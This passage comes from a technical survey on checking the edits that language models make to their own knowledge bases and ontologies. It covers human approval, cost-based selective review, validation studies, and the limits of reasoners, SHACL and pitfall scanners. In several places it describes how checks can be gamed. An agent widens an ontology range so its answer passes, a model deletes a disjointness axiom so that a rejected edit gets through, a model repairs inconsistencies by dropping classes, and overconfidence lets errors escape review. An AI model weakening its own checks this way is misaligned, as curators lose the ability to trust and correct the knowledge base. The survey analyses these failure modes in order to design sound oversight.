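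The same proposal includes a program that would check agents' answers against the ontology, for example whether a financial figure falls within the range the ontology gives for it. This creates a good reason for outside approval that the biomedical projects don't have. An agent that could edit the ontology freely could widen the range, and its next answer would pass. It could also do this by accident, if it misread one unusual report. The approval process is still a design. The 1,800 accompanying experimental runs tested whether agents do better when given an ontology, and none involved changing it.

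### Whether approval can keep up

The main objection is that people can't review edits as fast as models write them. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* (2026), a draft paper, says that human review "does not scale and in practice degrades to rubber-stamping." Its first author, Christopher Mungall, also co-wrote the Cell Ontology and KGCL papers, so he knows these review systems well.

Mungall and his coauthors work on a knowledge base that covers more than 1,600 disorders and contains tens of thousands of pieces of evidence. If there were 30,000 and a curator needed five minutes to compare each with its source, one full check would take 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Wood and colleagues estimate that there are only 100 to 200 full-time professional curators of biological knowledge bases worldwide.

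The draft proposes that people write the schema and a set of automated tests, and that software block any edit that fails them. It concedes that these tests can't catch a real quotation that has nothing to do with the claim, or an overly broad term, and that these errors still need review by a person or another model. The draft has no data yet on how often curators approve edits they haven't checked. Its reference on this point is a placeholder, and the planned evaluation hasn't been run.

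The harm from delay is visible in a major catalog of genetic research. As of August 2026, 4,494 of its studies had the label "blood metabolite level" because terms for the specific substances didn't exist. One of these studies measured cholesterol sulfate, but the label is too general for software to connect the study to cholesterol data in other databases.

Supporters of approval reply that a person can still make the decision while almost everything else gets faster. Wood and colleagues recommend that AI do routine tasks and curators evaluate the results. Some evidence supports this division of labor. In McLaughlin and colleagues' test, which involved importing 104 existing terms and creating five new ones, the agents took between 42 and 61 minutes and the curators between 78 and 175. The curators' times included quality control, which the agents' work would still need, so the actual time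 saved is less than these figures suggest. Still, the curators had released 97 agent-drafted terms by May 2026, including some for specific metabolites.

The Cell Ontology is now released more often too, about once a month compared with once or twice a year before. Tan and colleagues credit this mainly to better software for building and testing it. Expert approval is clearly practical at the ontology's current size. It has 3,228 terms and has added a little over 1,000 since 2019, so even an hour's review of each new term would take only a few weeks of work a year.

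Hegde and colleagues have drafted a "provisional mode" that would make the wait for approval less of a problem. A proposed change would be attached to its term in the ontology as a note, but wouldn't take effect until a curator accepted it. Users could search for pending changes and decide whether to take them into account.

The time needed for checking limits how much faster drafting can help. If a curator needs 50 minutes to draft an edit and ten to check it, giving the drafting to a model lets the curator handle six times as many edits. Any further gain has to come from faster checking. The Cell Ontology team is developing a program, CLARA, to compare claims with their references before an editor sees them. McLaughlin and colleagues plan to give the same task to several agents and measure how far they agree before a curator reviews the result.

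McLaughlin and colleagues already have agents write reports that match each statement in a definition to a sentence in a published paper. But they acknowledge that curators have limited capacity to review these reports, and that agents assigned to review them could introduce errors of their own.

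## The case for reviewing only the risky edits

Curators may not have time to check every edit, so supporters of selective review would let automated validation settle routine ones, such as a new synonym or a repaired link. A person would review the edits that are likely to be wrong or would do a lot of damage if they were. Schema edits would almost always go to a person, because a bad one can weaken later checks. NELL worked roughly this way, with people approving its rules but not its individual facts.

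### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an edit has passed the automated checks. Let p be the probability that it is wrong anyway, r the probability that a reviewer would catch the error, D the damage the error would do in the store, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected damage is pD. With one, it falls to p(1 − r)D, but somebody has to pay c. Review therefore pays when

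p × r × D > c.

In the earlier example, 9.5% of the edits that passed were wrong, so p is 0.095. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer catches 80% of errors and that each review costs $5. If a wrong edit would do $20 of damage, a review saves $1.52 on average, which is less than it costs, so it's better to skip the review. If a wrong edit would do $5,000 of damage, a review saves $380 on average and is worth doing. The two options break even when a wrong edit would do about $66 of damage.

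By the same rule, review saves money when the error rate is above c/(rD). That threshold is 31% for a $20 mistake, but 0.125%, or one wrong edit in 800, for a $5,000 mistake. People should therefore check the kinds of edit where a mistake would be very harmful, even if the model almost always gets them right.

Software would normally discard edits that the automated checks have flagged, so the benefit of reviewing them comes from rescuing correct ones. In the earlier example, 40 of the 160 flagged edits were correct. If a reviewer recognized 80% of those and approved no wrong ones, reviewing all 160 would pay for itself as long as a correct edit was worth more than $25.

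D is usually largest for widely used stores such as the Gene Ontology. A false claim can also do more damage in a store than in a single answer. In *SimSkill*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that runs traffic simulations and writes its own wiki about what it learns. They favor strict checks while the agent is learning, because an error in the wiki can affect many later tasks. The agent's answers to users could need less checking if speed or cost mattered more.

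The value of r should be the chance that a review leaves the statement completely correct, which may be lower than the chance that the reviewer notices something wrong. Suppose a model has misidentified a company that appears in 50 facts. Correcting the company could fix many of them at once, but any that also has the wrong relation will still be wrong. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated reviews of facts that language models had extracted from documents. One method ranked shared entities by their error rate times the number of facts that mentioned them. It left 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points more of the errors in place than a method that considered whether each repair would be complete.

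### Nine ways to divide the checking

*Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop* (Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of dividing the checking between people and language models. The study used the Computer Science Knowledge Graph, which holds 41 million statements, such as (support vector machine, outperforms, decision tree), that software extracted from research papers. This setting is related to a model editing its own knowledge base, but the language models in the study only checked statements.

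The extraction software already had automatic checks. It kept triples that came from at least five papers and used a small language model to decide which of the others to keep. An ontology check then removed triples that linked the wrong kinds of things. About 34% of the triples the small model discarded were correct, and 35% of those it kept were wrong.

The test set of 3,600 triples included some that were well supported, some that the checks had discarded and some with a randomly swapped subject or object. Three senior researchers had already labeled each triple true or false, and the majority label served as the correct answer. In the first experiment, Tsaneva and colleagues simulated a human reviewer by picking one of those three labels at random. In the second, four PhD researchers reviewed triples from a sample of 600 and could look up the original papers.

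The table shows results with GPT-4o as the language model. The accepted-error share is 100% minus precision. Recall is the share of correct triples that the system accepted, and F1 combines precision and recall into one score. The last column comes from the second experiment, which used real reviewers.

| Who checks what | Precision | Recall | F1 | Triples a person checked | F1, second experiment |
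| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original automatic checks only | 75% | 79% | 77% | 0 | 75% |
| A person checks every triple, with no automatic checks | 88% | 87% | 87% | 3,600 | 64% (estimate) |
| A person checks every triple that passes | 93% | 71% | 81% | 1,800 | 56% |
| A person checks passing triples from few papers | 83% | 77% | 80% | 600 | 72% |
| A person checks passing triples from few papers, and GPT-4o checks those from many | 90% | 66% | 76% | 600 | 68% |
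| A person decides when GPT-4o disagrees with the small model | 80% | 82% | 81% | 423 | 77% |
| A person decides when GPT-4o would keep a triple the small model discarded | 75% | 83% | 79% | 158 | 76% |
| GPT-4o checks every triple that passes | 87% | 62% | 72% | 0 | 70% |
| GPT-4o has the final say on triples from few papers | 78% | 77% | 77% | 0 | 77% |
| GPT-4o checks every triple, with no other checks | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 69% |

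In the first experiment, precision and recall both rose when a person reviewed only the triples on which GPT-4o and the small model disagreed, which were just 12% of the total. Reviewing every passing triple gave the same F1 and took more than four times as many checks, but it cut the accepted-error share to 7%, compared with 20% for reviewing only disagreements. For a medical knowledge base, that difference could easily justify the extra work.

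With real reviewers, the advantage of selective review nearly disappeared. For GPT-4o, F1 was 77% whether a person or the model settled the disagreements. For Claude Sonnet it was 79% either way, and for Llama 3.3 it was 78% with people and 77% without. In the simulation, human review had improved F1 by two to four points in the same comparison.

One reason is that the simulated reviewers had helped set the correct answers, so they were likely to agree with those answers. Tsaneva and colleagues also point out that the real reviewers were less experienced. These reviewers may sometimes have been right when the senior researchers were wrong, but we can't tell that from the study.

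Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues presented an earlier version of the study, *Enhancing Scientific Knowledge Graph Generation Pipelines with LLMs and Human-in-the-Loop*, at a workshop in November 2024. It used only simulated reviewers. Precision rose from 75% to 87% when GPT-4o checked every passing triple, and to 93% when a simulated person did. Sending the simulated reviewers only the disagreements raised F1 from 77% to 81% and took 449 checks.

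In the 2024 paper, a simulated person who checked every passing triple achieved 93% precision and 69% recall on what seems to be the same sample of 600 triples that the PhD researchers later worked on. The real reviewers achieved 81% precision and 42% recall. Anyone who estimates r from simulated reviewers could therefore set it much too high.

The language models in these studies date from 2024 and judged triples in batches of 100 without seeing the papers. A current model with access to the papers would probably do better, so a junior reviewer would find it even harder to improve on its decisions.

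Even selective review can take a lot of work at this scale. Checking just 1% of the graph's 41 million statements, at one minute each, would take a person more than 6,800 hours, or over three years of full-time work.

### Reading ten edits out of 109

A reviewer can also save time by reading a sample of similar edits and approving the rest together. The October 2026 case study in *Continuous Ontology Assurance through External Resources* includes an example, using an ontology of programming languages, software tools and related concepts. A policy requires every entry to have exactly one link to an English Wikipedia article, and 405 of the 600 entries complied at the start.

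A language model examined each entry and decided whether to keep its link, replace it or add one. Software checked simple things, such as whether the proposed article existed. It also wrote and ran 1,117 database queries and updates. All 600 entries then complied with the policy.

| The model's verdict | Entries | What a person checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support (keep the existing link) | 287 | Nothing |
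| Replace (change or combine existing links) | 204 | Every proposal, all of which were confirmed |
| Resolve (add a link where there was none) | 109 | The first ten, followed by approval of the whole package |

The policy covers only the number and format of links, so an entry can comply fully and still link to the wrong article. For example, the entry for the software tool Ant could link to the Wikipedia article on the insect.

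The reviewer could have used the time better by checking more of the additions. Almost all the replacements merged duplicate links or swapped a link to DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, for one to Wikipedia itself. The 109 additions left much more room for error because the model had to choose an article for an entry with no existing link, yet the reviewer checked only ten of them.

Leaving the "support" verdicts unchecked is easier to defend because, according to the case study, somebody had chosen those links deliberately and the model now agreed. A mistaken "support" verdict would also only leave an old error in place, whereas a wrong addition puts a false link in the store, where later users may assume a person approved it.

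Suppose all ten additions the person read were correct. If half of the 109 additions had been wrong, ten chosen at random would all be correct less than once in 1,000 tries. A sample of ten is therefore likely to reveal a serious failure, such as a model misunderstanding its instructions and making the same mistake on most entries.

A random sample of ten is much less informative about moderate error rates. If 11 of the 109 additions were wrong, the sample would miss all of them about a third of the time. If 27 were wrong, it would still miss them all about once in 20 tries, so ten correct additions can't rule out a 25% error rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

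*Estimating Bernoulli trial probability from a small sample* (2011) works through a similar problem with five trials and no failures. The standard method puts the failure rate at zero, with no margin of error. An exact calculation gives an 80% confidence interval from 1.7% to 31.9%. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) recommends reporting confidence intervals when people inspect part of a labeled dataset, and warns that approximate formulas can give sample sizes that are too small.

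These calculations assume a random sample, but the person read the first ten. If the list began with famous programming languages, the model would have found their articles easily. The obscure tools, where a wrong article is more likely, could all have come later. Even a good sample only estimates how many edits are wrong, and somebody still has to find them.

If six of the 109 additions were wrong, the person would need to read 42 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading all 109 would take less than four hours at two minutes each, so sampling didn't save much time here. Sampling is far more useful for large batches. If 5% of 10,000 edits were wrong, a random sample of 59 would give the same 95% chance.

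### Estimating which edits are risky

The decision rule is close to Chow's rule from statistics, which says that a system should decline to make a prediction when the expected loss from a mistake is higher than the loss from declining. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that can decline, dates the rule to 1970. Selective review adds a person who takes over the difficult cases and sometimes gets them wrong.

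Either rule requires an estimate of p, and some designs take it from the model's own confidence. *Full-Stack Knowledge Graph and LLM Framework for Post-Quantum Cyber Readiness* (2026) describes a map of an organization's computer systems and their connections. A person reviews certain kinds of connection if the model's confidence is below 0.7, and the threshold for more general judgments is 0.5. Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, also use 0.7, but they send edits below the threshold to other language models for discussion. Language models also act as the "domain experts" that then approve facts.

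A single confidence threshold ignores the damage an edit could do. With the illustrative costs above, a threshold of 0.7 is right if a wrong edit does about $21 of damage. If an edit could do $5,000 of damage, a person should review it whenever confidence is below about 99.9%. Probably few models can reliably distinguish 99.9% confidence from 99%.

A model can also decline to judge an edit when it is unsure. In *GRACE* (2026), a language model abstained on 13 of 29 borderline claims, so a person would have had to settle 45% of them. Human validators abstained on only one and rejected 17, while the model rejected six. There was no answer key to show which judgments were right.

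Lin and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which facts to review. Their simulated reviewer could check 30% of the facts and corrected every error it saw. The table gives the number of errors found in facts that two models extracted from 500 documents. The figures for random choice are calculated from each model's overall error rate.

| How the facts were chosen | Errors found, Qwen3.5-27B | Errors found, GPT-4.1 |
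| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | about 1,510 | about 1,755 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 2,212 | 2,314 |
| A second model's check | 2,325 | 2,507 |
| A trained error predictor | 2,441 | 2,437 |
| A trained predictor plus the second model's check | 2,489 | 2,518 |
| Perfect choice | 2,608 | 2,532 |

Even stated confidence was much better than chance, and a second model's check was almost perfect for GPT-4.1's facts. The trained predictors did well too, but they learned from thousands of facts already labeled right or wrong, which a new knowledge base wouldn't have.

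Selective review would probably be harder in a well-kept store than these results suggest. Qwen got 58% of its facts wrong and GPT-4.1 got 69% wrong, so errors were easy to find, whereas a well-kept store would have only a few among thousands of correct facts. At these error rates, reviewing 30% of the facts also isn't enough. Even if every fact chosen for review had been wrong, more than 2,400 errors would have remained among Qwen's facts.

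Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, offers a test with far more correct edits. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) covers 3.9 million changes that users proposed to other people's posts. Reviewers rejected about 16% of them. People wrote these edits, so this is again only an approximate comparison with a language model editing its own knowledge base.

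Shanto and colleagues trained a model on 35 features of each edit to predict which ones reviewers would reject. Sending the riskiest 52.3% to a person caught 80.8% of the rejected edits, while sending 14.6% saved more review time but caught only 41.7%. If the test edits had the same overall rejection rate, reviewers would have rejected about 6% of the unreviewed edits in the first case and about 11% in the second.

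Rejected edits weren't always harmful, though. In a sample of 690, more than half did little to improve the post, and about a quarter introduced something incorrect or harmful. Reviewers relying on a system that predicts rejection might spend much of their time on trivial changes.

On a separate set of 500 edits, GPT-4o and two other general-purpose language models, given no examples to learn from, caught between 24% and 31% of the rejected edits, compared with 78% for the trained model. Newer language models might do better. The best predictor of whether reviewers would reject an edit was how often they had accepted the same user's earlier edits, which is less useful when one model writes every edit. Curators could instead record how often the model is wrong about each topic, source or kind of edit, but they would have to review enough of its work to find out.

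The main weakness of selective review is that it needs a reliable risk estimate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* says Chow's rule isn't appropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data, because the scores are then inexact. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

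Suppose an edit would do $500 of damage if it were wrong, and the model is 99% confident in it. A $5 review appears to save only $4 on average, so the software skips it. If the model is actually wrong about 10% of such edits, a review would save $40 on average. Nobody reads the skipped edits, so the model can keep making the same mistake without anyone noticing that it is overconfident.

Curators could detect this by reviewing a random sample of the edits that the system rates as safe. The sample has to be larger when the edits could do more damage. For edits that could do $5,000 of damage, skipping review makes sense only if fewer than one in 800 is wrong. To establish that with 95% confidence, a reviewer who never missed an error would have to read about 2,400 of them and find no mistakes, which would cost $12,000.

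## What consistency tests catch and what they miss

All three positions include some automated testing. Even the Cell Ontology, where a curator approves every edit, runs tests on each change first. Consistency tests take little effort to run and give the same result every time, but they catch only errors that break a written rule.

### Five kinds of test

The simplest test is parsing, which checks whether a program can read the edit. It catches a missing bracket or a malformed name but doesn't check what the edit means.

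A reasoner can find two faults that are easy to confuse. An ontology is inconsistent if its statements contradict each other. A class is unsatisfiable if the axioms prevent anything from belonging to it. An ontology with an unsatisfiable class is still consistent as long as nobody has recorded a member of that class. In *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts the schema an agent will use, and the HermiT reasoner checks the draft for both faults. A draft that fails goes back to the model with HermiT's counterexamples.

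Reasoners are fast on small ontologies but take far longer on large collections. HermiT took about four seconds on an ontology with a few hundred axioms, according to *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026). Mücke and Scherp (2025), in *Consistency Checking of OWL Ontologies using Graph Language Models*, needed 122 hours to run HermiT on their collection. They trained a language model to recognize inconsistent ontologies, and it was 20 times faster and right 95% of the time. The model could be useful for a quick first pass, but it lacks the main advantage of a reasoner, whose results follow from the axioms.

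SHACL is a language for writing constraints that data must meet, such as a rule that every record of a trained model must name its training data. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) gives an example in which a language model extracted a record of the AlchemBERT model's pretraining but left out the dataset. A SHACL check found the gap, and a second language model went back to the sources and added the missing triple. The software repeats this loop until the check finds no more violations. At that point every required value is present, though some could still be wrong.

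A pitfall scanner looks for design choices that often cause trouble. The best known is OOPS!, whose developers built its catalog of pitfalls by studying more than 693 ontologies. It flags, for example, a class that isn't connected to anything or two classes that seem to be synonyms. These flags are only suggestions, as its mistakes on the dietary ontology showed.

Lisena, Plu and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in AI-Generated Ontologies*, built a similar scanner for mistakes that language models tend to make. They ran it on two model-written ontologies. Its reasoner-based test found no logical inconsistencies in either, but the scanner flagged 8% to 9% of the classes as having a parent class that seemed to conflict with them. One ontology, for example, listed asset protection as a kind of wrongdoing. Lisena and colleagues caution that some flags across their tests are acceptable design choices.

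A competency question is one that the ontology should be able to answer, such as "Which drugs treat influenza?" Engineers usually test only whether the ontology has the vocabulary needed to answer it, as Soularidis and colleagues did with their wildfire questions, so an ontology can pass even if it would give a false answer.

### Five edits to a small ontology

Suppose an ontology has three classes, Drug, Disease and Doctor. It lists metformin as a drug, type 2 diabetes and influenza as diseases, and Dr. Lee as a doctor. Under its axioms, nothing is both a drug and a disease, and the subject of "treats" is always a drug and the object always a disease. A SHACL constraint also requires the subject to be recorded as a drug and the object as a disease.

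A model now proposes five edits, and software tests each one separately against this starting version. All five parse correctly.

| Edit | Should it go in? | Reasoner | SHACL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add (Metformin, treats, Type 2 Diabetes) | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Add (Metformin, treats, Influenza) | No | Passes | Passes |
| Add the class Drug Allergy under both Drug and Disease | No | Reports an unsatisfiable class | Passes |
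| Add (Dr. Lee, treats, Influenza) | No | Passes, and infers that Dr. Lee is a drug | Flags |
| Delete the axiom that nothing is both a drug and a disease | No | Passes | Passes |

The reasoner catches one of the four bad edits, SHACL catches another, and neither catches the other two. A competency question could catch the false claim about influenza if somebody had stored the correct list of influenza drugs, but it would then also flag every newly discovered treatment.

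The Drug Allergy edit is dangerous if the software checks only whether the ontology is consistent. The edit passes because the ontology stays consistent while the new class has no members. When somebody later records a patient's penicillin allergy as a member of the class, the ontology becomes inconsistent and the test rejects that edit, even though it is correct. Something like this may have happened in Lisena and colleagues' study. One of their ontologies made Data Provider a subclass of Company and also stated that nothing is both. This meant that nothing could be a data provider, but the reasoner-based test reported no fault.

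The two tests give different results for Dr. Lee because they treat missing information differently. OWL makes an open-world assumption, so a fact missing from the store may still be true. The axiom about "treats" therefore lets the reasoner conclude that anything that treats a disease is a drug, including Dr. Lee, and doesn't forbid a doctor as the subject. The reasoner would find a contradiction only if another axiom stated that no doctor is a drug.

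SHACL makes a closed-world assumption, which means it treats the store's records as complete for the test. Dr. Lee isn't recorded as a drug, so the edit fails. But if the software runs the reasoner first and saves its conclusions, Dr. Lee is already recorded as a drug when SHACL runs, and the edit passes.

The closed-world view causes false alarms. Suppose the model adds the true fact (Oseltamivir, treats, Influenza) before anyone has listed oseltamivir as a drug. SHACL flags the edit, while the reasoner correctly infers that oseltamivir is a drug. This would happen often in a growing knowledge base, which regularly gets new names. The software could require the model to state the class of each new name, but then the test would depend on the model getting the class right.

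### When an edit changes the rules

An edit that deletes the axiom about drugs and diseases passes the consistency test because removing an axiom can't create a contradiction in a consistent OWL ontology. The Drug Allergy edit then passes too, as does an edit that lists metformin as a disease. A schema edit like this changes the rules software uses to check every later edit. Rejecting a bad fact edit doesn't protect the knowledge base if the model can delete the axiom and propose the same edit again.

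Disjointness axioms, which declare that two classes have no members in common, are especially important to reasoners. Mücke and Scherp list 14 patterns for deliberately making an ontology inconsistent, and 13 of them include a disjointness axiom. Other contradictions are possible, such as two birth dates for a person who can have only one, but a reasoner has much less basis for detecting contradictions in an ontology without disjointness axioms.

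Many ontologies have few disjointness axioms. Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology Learning with LLMs*, collected nine published ontologies on subjects from railways to pizza, and six had eight or fewer. The railway ontology had only four among its 7,021 triples. Language models may not be good at adding the missing axioms. According to *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026), recent research found that models are significantly better at identifying subclasses than at identifying disjointness axioms or the classes a relation can link.

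The OOPS! catalog includes missing disjointness, so the tool might warn about the deletion. But the open-source version that *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* describes has only seven of the catalog's checks, and missing disjointness isn't among them.

A model can weaken the rules as a side effect of fixing errors. In *LLMs4Life* (Fathallah, Staab and Algergawy, 2024), software sent the errors that reasoners found back to GPT-4o, which often fixed inconsistencies by leaving out crucial properties or classes. This works because deleting one of two conflicting statements always ends the conflict. Reviewers should therefore be more suspicious of an edit that passes only after several rounds of repair than of one that passes the first time, and they should check what the repairs removed.

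Edits to facts can also change the standard they are checked against if the software mixes them with the reference data. *Keeping track of errors* (2026) describes this problem in a database of Europe's railways, which combines data from many railway operators with official lists of categories. When a constraint looks up a category in the merged data, it can find one that an operator added itself, so the submission passes when it should fail. The proposed solution is to specify exactly which data each constraint can use.

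Software for a model-edited store could do the same by testing fact edits against a copy of the schema that the model can't change. Zhang and colleagues' system does something similar. The model can revise the schema during a construction stage, but the software freezes it before the agent starts on new tasks.

### Definitions that don't match their axioms

Consistency tests miss mistakes that change an ontology's meaning without creating a contradiction. Suppose an engineer wants to record that every famous actor plays a main character. In *Knowledge Engineering with Large Language Models*, Tsaneva, Herwanto and colleagues point out that a common way to write this also implies that every actor who plays a main character is famous. They tested four language models on finding mistakes of this type in ontologies built by students. DeepSeek V3 did best, with an F1 score of 66%. The models are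 now old, and current ones would probably do better.

In *VSPO*, Choi, Hwang and Lee (2025) studied cases where a term's written definition doesn't match its axioms. One definition describes herbivores as animals that eat only plants or parts of plants. In their altered version, the axiom requires everything a herbivore eats to be both a plant and part of a plant. An animal that eats whole plants would no longer qualify, but nothing in the ontology contradicts the axiom, so a reasoner finds no inconsistency.

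Choi and colleagues trained a small Llama model to write competency questions that expose such mismatches. They had GPT-4.1 write definitions for terms from six ontologies based on the axioms, then created mismatches by removing an axiom, leaving one out of the definition, or swapping "and" with "or" and "some" with "only". For the herbivore, one of the trained model's questions was whether it eats only things that are either plants or parts of plants. A person who answers yes and then reads the axiom will notice the mistake. GPT-4.1 instead produced a question about which animals are herbivores, which doesn't help find the error.

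On 195 test cases, 75% of the trained model's questions about mismatches were close to a reference question, and they matched 62% of the reference questions. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 49% and 34%. These scores measure similarity in meaning, which is a weak test here because two questions that differ only in "and" and "or" count as very similar. That difference is the whole error in the herbivore example. Another of the trained model's questions asked about "what is both a plant or a part of a plant", which confuses the distinction it was supposed to test.

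The experiment also used more precise definitions than most real ontologies, whose definitions are often short or vague. Choi and colleagues say a person still has to check the questions, so their method works best for directing a reviewer's attention. Asking "Can anything be both a drug and a disease?" would reveal the deleted axiom in the earlier example, if someone knew to ask it again after each schema edit.

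### Passing every test in OntoExtend

The best case for these tests comes from *OntoExtend* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a language model adds to an existing ontology. Lippolis and colleagues removed classes from an ontology at Bosch, the engineering company, and from an EU project's circular-economy ontologies, then wrote 39 competency questions about the missing parts. For each question, the system found related parts of the ontology, and either GPT-5 or o1-preview wrote an addition. Software checked the addition's syntax and whether it followed local conventions, and an addition that failed was retried or flagged.

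The researchers then ran a reasoner and OOPS! on the extended ontologies, and two engineers tested the competency questions. Six engineers, three for each setting, also rated the additions from 1 to 5. A correctness score of 3 means the syntax was right but the meaning was wrong. A completeness score of 3 means roughly 11% to 25% of the addition needed revision.

| | Bosch | EU project |
| --- | --- | --- |
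| Additions from both models | 38 | 40 |
| Competency questions passed | 100% | 100% |
| OOPS! warnings | 141 | 13 |
| Average correctness, out of 5 | 4.9–5.0 | 3.7 |
| Average completeness, out of 5 | 4.5–4.6 | 2.9–3.1 |

The additions had almost no syntax errors and no new pitfalls that OOPS! rates as important or critical. Fewer than 2% of the new classes and relations were unnecessary, compared with around 30% in earlier work on ontologies that models wrote from scratch. At Bosch the results needed only minor changes. Tests that remove broken syntax and missing declarations before an engineer looks at a draft are worth running, but the study had no version without them, so it can't show how much they contributed to the quality.

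However, the test results barely indicated which additions needed more work. Both sets passed every competency question, and OOPS! gave far more warnings about the set that engineers preferred. Those warnings were about missing annotations, which the Bosch ontology doesn't use and the model had correctly left out. In the EU project, engineers found new classes that should have been linked to existing ones, relations with the wrong kind of subject, and restrictions that changed the meaning. They also found syntax errors in o1-preview's work that the tools had missed.

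Lippolis and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the EU project's questions, which left more decisions to the model. The Bosch questions had already settled most of those decisions. If this explanation is right, consistency tests are more useful when a person has specified the edit precisely than when a model decides what to add.

### An ontology as a judge of answers

None of these studies measured how often the tests flag correct work. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) measured this for query answers, which differ from edits but involve many of the same rules. An AI agent wrote a formal query to answer a question about a knowledge base, and software then checked the query and its results against an ontology. For example, if only people can have birth dates and no city is a person, the software should flag a query for Dublin's birth date.

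The main experiment used UniProt, a large database of proteins. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered 210 questions three times each. The software could check 3,383 of the 4,410 answers, and about 15.5% of those 3,383 were wrong. Orzechowski and colleagues also took correct queries and planted 9,753 faults that each changed the answer, and they kept 3,630 correct queries as controls.

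The researchers compared three sources of rules. UniProt publishes the curated ontology. For the data-derived ontology, a program recorded which combinations of classes and relations occur at least five times in the data. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the others from a summary of the data. For three of these, they masked the summary by replacing names with meaningless codes, which made it harder for Opus to rely on its memory of UniProt's own ontology.

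| Source of the rules | Catch rate, real answers | False-alarm rate, real answers | Catch rate, planted faults | False-alarm rate, control queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curated | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
| Data-derived | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Written by Opus, names visible | 6.7–43.4% | 3.2–24.3% | 54.5–69.6% | 1.2–29.4% |
| Written by Opus, names masked | 5.0% | 1.8% | 55.2–56.4% | 1.2–1.3% |
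| None (retry if the query returns nothing) | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0.0% |

Testing with planted faults overstates how well every check works. Most of the planted faults produced an empty result, which a program could detect without an ontology, whereas almost all of the agents' real mistakes produced a plausible answer.

On real answers, the curated ontology flagged correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. Only 17.1% of its flags fell on wrong answers, 1.6 percentage points more than random flagging would achieve, and that difference is within the margin of error. Discarding the flagged answers would have reduced the share of wrong ones from 15.5% to 15.2%. The data-derived ontology would have reduced it only to 14.9%, because it flagged few answers, right or wrong.

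In the study's central comparison, the curated ontology's false-alarm rate on the control queries was 15.7 percentage points higher than the average for the three masked ontologies (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 17.9), with each question counted equally. But the masked ontologies caught only one in 20 wrong answers, and ontologies that two other models wrote by the same method flagged about 60% of correct queries, so the result doesn't mean that model-written ontologies are generally better checks.

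Two reviewers examined a sample of the curated ontology's false alarms. They agreed on the cause of 28, of which 17 came from terms that the data used but the ontology didn't declare. The other 11 came from reading open-world rules as closed-world, as in the oseltamivir example. UniProt's ontology also contradicts its own data. For instance, it requires one value to be a decimal number, but all 139 recorded values are whole numbers.

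Results varied on other data. When Sonnet answered harder, human-written questions about UniProt, the curated ontology's flags were 8.7 points more precise than random ones. On Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, they were no better than random. On a private knowledge base, the curated ontology flagged 56% to 73% of correct answers, depending on the model. An expert then spent three hours matching the ontology's terms to those in the data, which raised the range to 70% to 85%.

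Disjointness axioms flagged no answer that another rule hadn't already flagged, although UniProt's ontology had seven and Opus added between 73 and 759 to each masked ontology. This may be because the software always ran an extra check for anything that would have to belong to two classes with no subclass in common, which catches many of the same errors. A reasoner that tests an edit doesn't have that check and relies on the axioms, so this result is a poor reason to let a model delete them.

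The results most relevant to edits are for mistakes that keep the types correct. Some planted faults changed a query's meaning, for example by selecting the largest value instead of the smallest, and the curated, data-derived and masked ontologies caught none of these. The curated ontology caught 3.1% of faults that replaced one item with another of the same type. The claim that metformin treats influenza is this kind of mistake, and storing it as an edit would not make it easier to catch.

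### From answers to edits

Flags did less harm in the experiment than their accuracy suggests, because a flag only made the agent try again, and agents usually kept answers that were already correct. With the curated ontology, retries that named the broken rule fixed 28 wrong answers and corrupted 5 correct ones. Other checks did worse. With one of the ontologies Opus wrote, retries corrupted 24% of the correct answers that had been flagged. When the agent's own model was the judge, it caught 40% of wrong answers, but retries fixed 40 answers and corrupted 83.

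A system that discards flagged edits has no such second chance, and at the curated ontology's false-alarm rate it would lose about one correct edit in six. If it sent them to a person instead, that person would spend most of their time on correct edits, unless the model was wrong much more often than these agents were. The exact rates won't carry over to other stores, since they depend heavily on how well an ontology describes its data. Curators can measure a test's false-alarm rate before turning it on by running it on facts they know to be correct.

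Using the same ontology to guide a model and to check it also seems to weaken the check. The curated ontology caught 14.3 percentage points fewer wrong answers when agents had it in their prompts than when they had the data-derived one. An agent that has read the rules probably breaks them less often, so its remaining mistakes are harder for those rules to catch. A model that edits its own knowledge base has usually read the ontology that will later test its edits.

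Deriving the rules from the data reduces false alarms, but when the model also writes the data, its repeated errors can become rules. The data-derived ontology accepts any pattern that occurs at least five times. If a model recorded five doctors as treating diseases and the software then updated its rules, a sixth such entry would pass the check.

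## Whether a model can check the facts behind its own edits

The false claim that metformin treats influenza passed every consistency test in the earlier example. Catching it requires evidence about what metformin does. Most designs ask a language model to judge the edit, and its judgment is most useful when the checker has information that the model proposing the edit lacked.

| Who or what checks the edit | Information the proposer lacked | Errors likely to get through |
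| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model, asked again | None | Whatever the model learned wrongly |
| Another model | What that model learned in training | Errors that both models learned |
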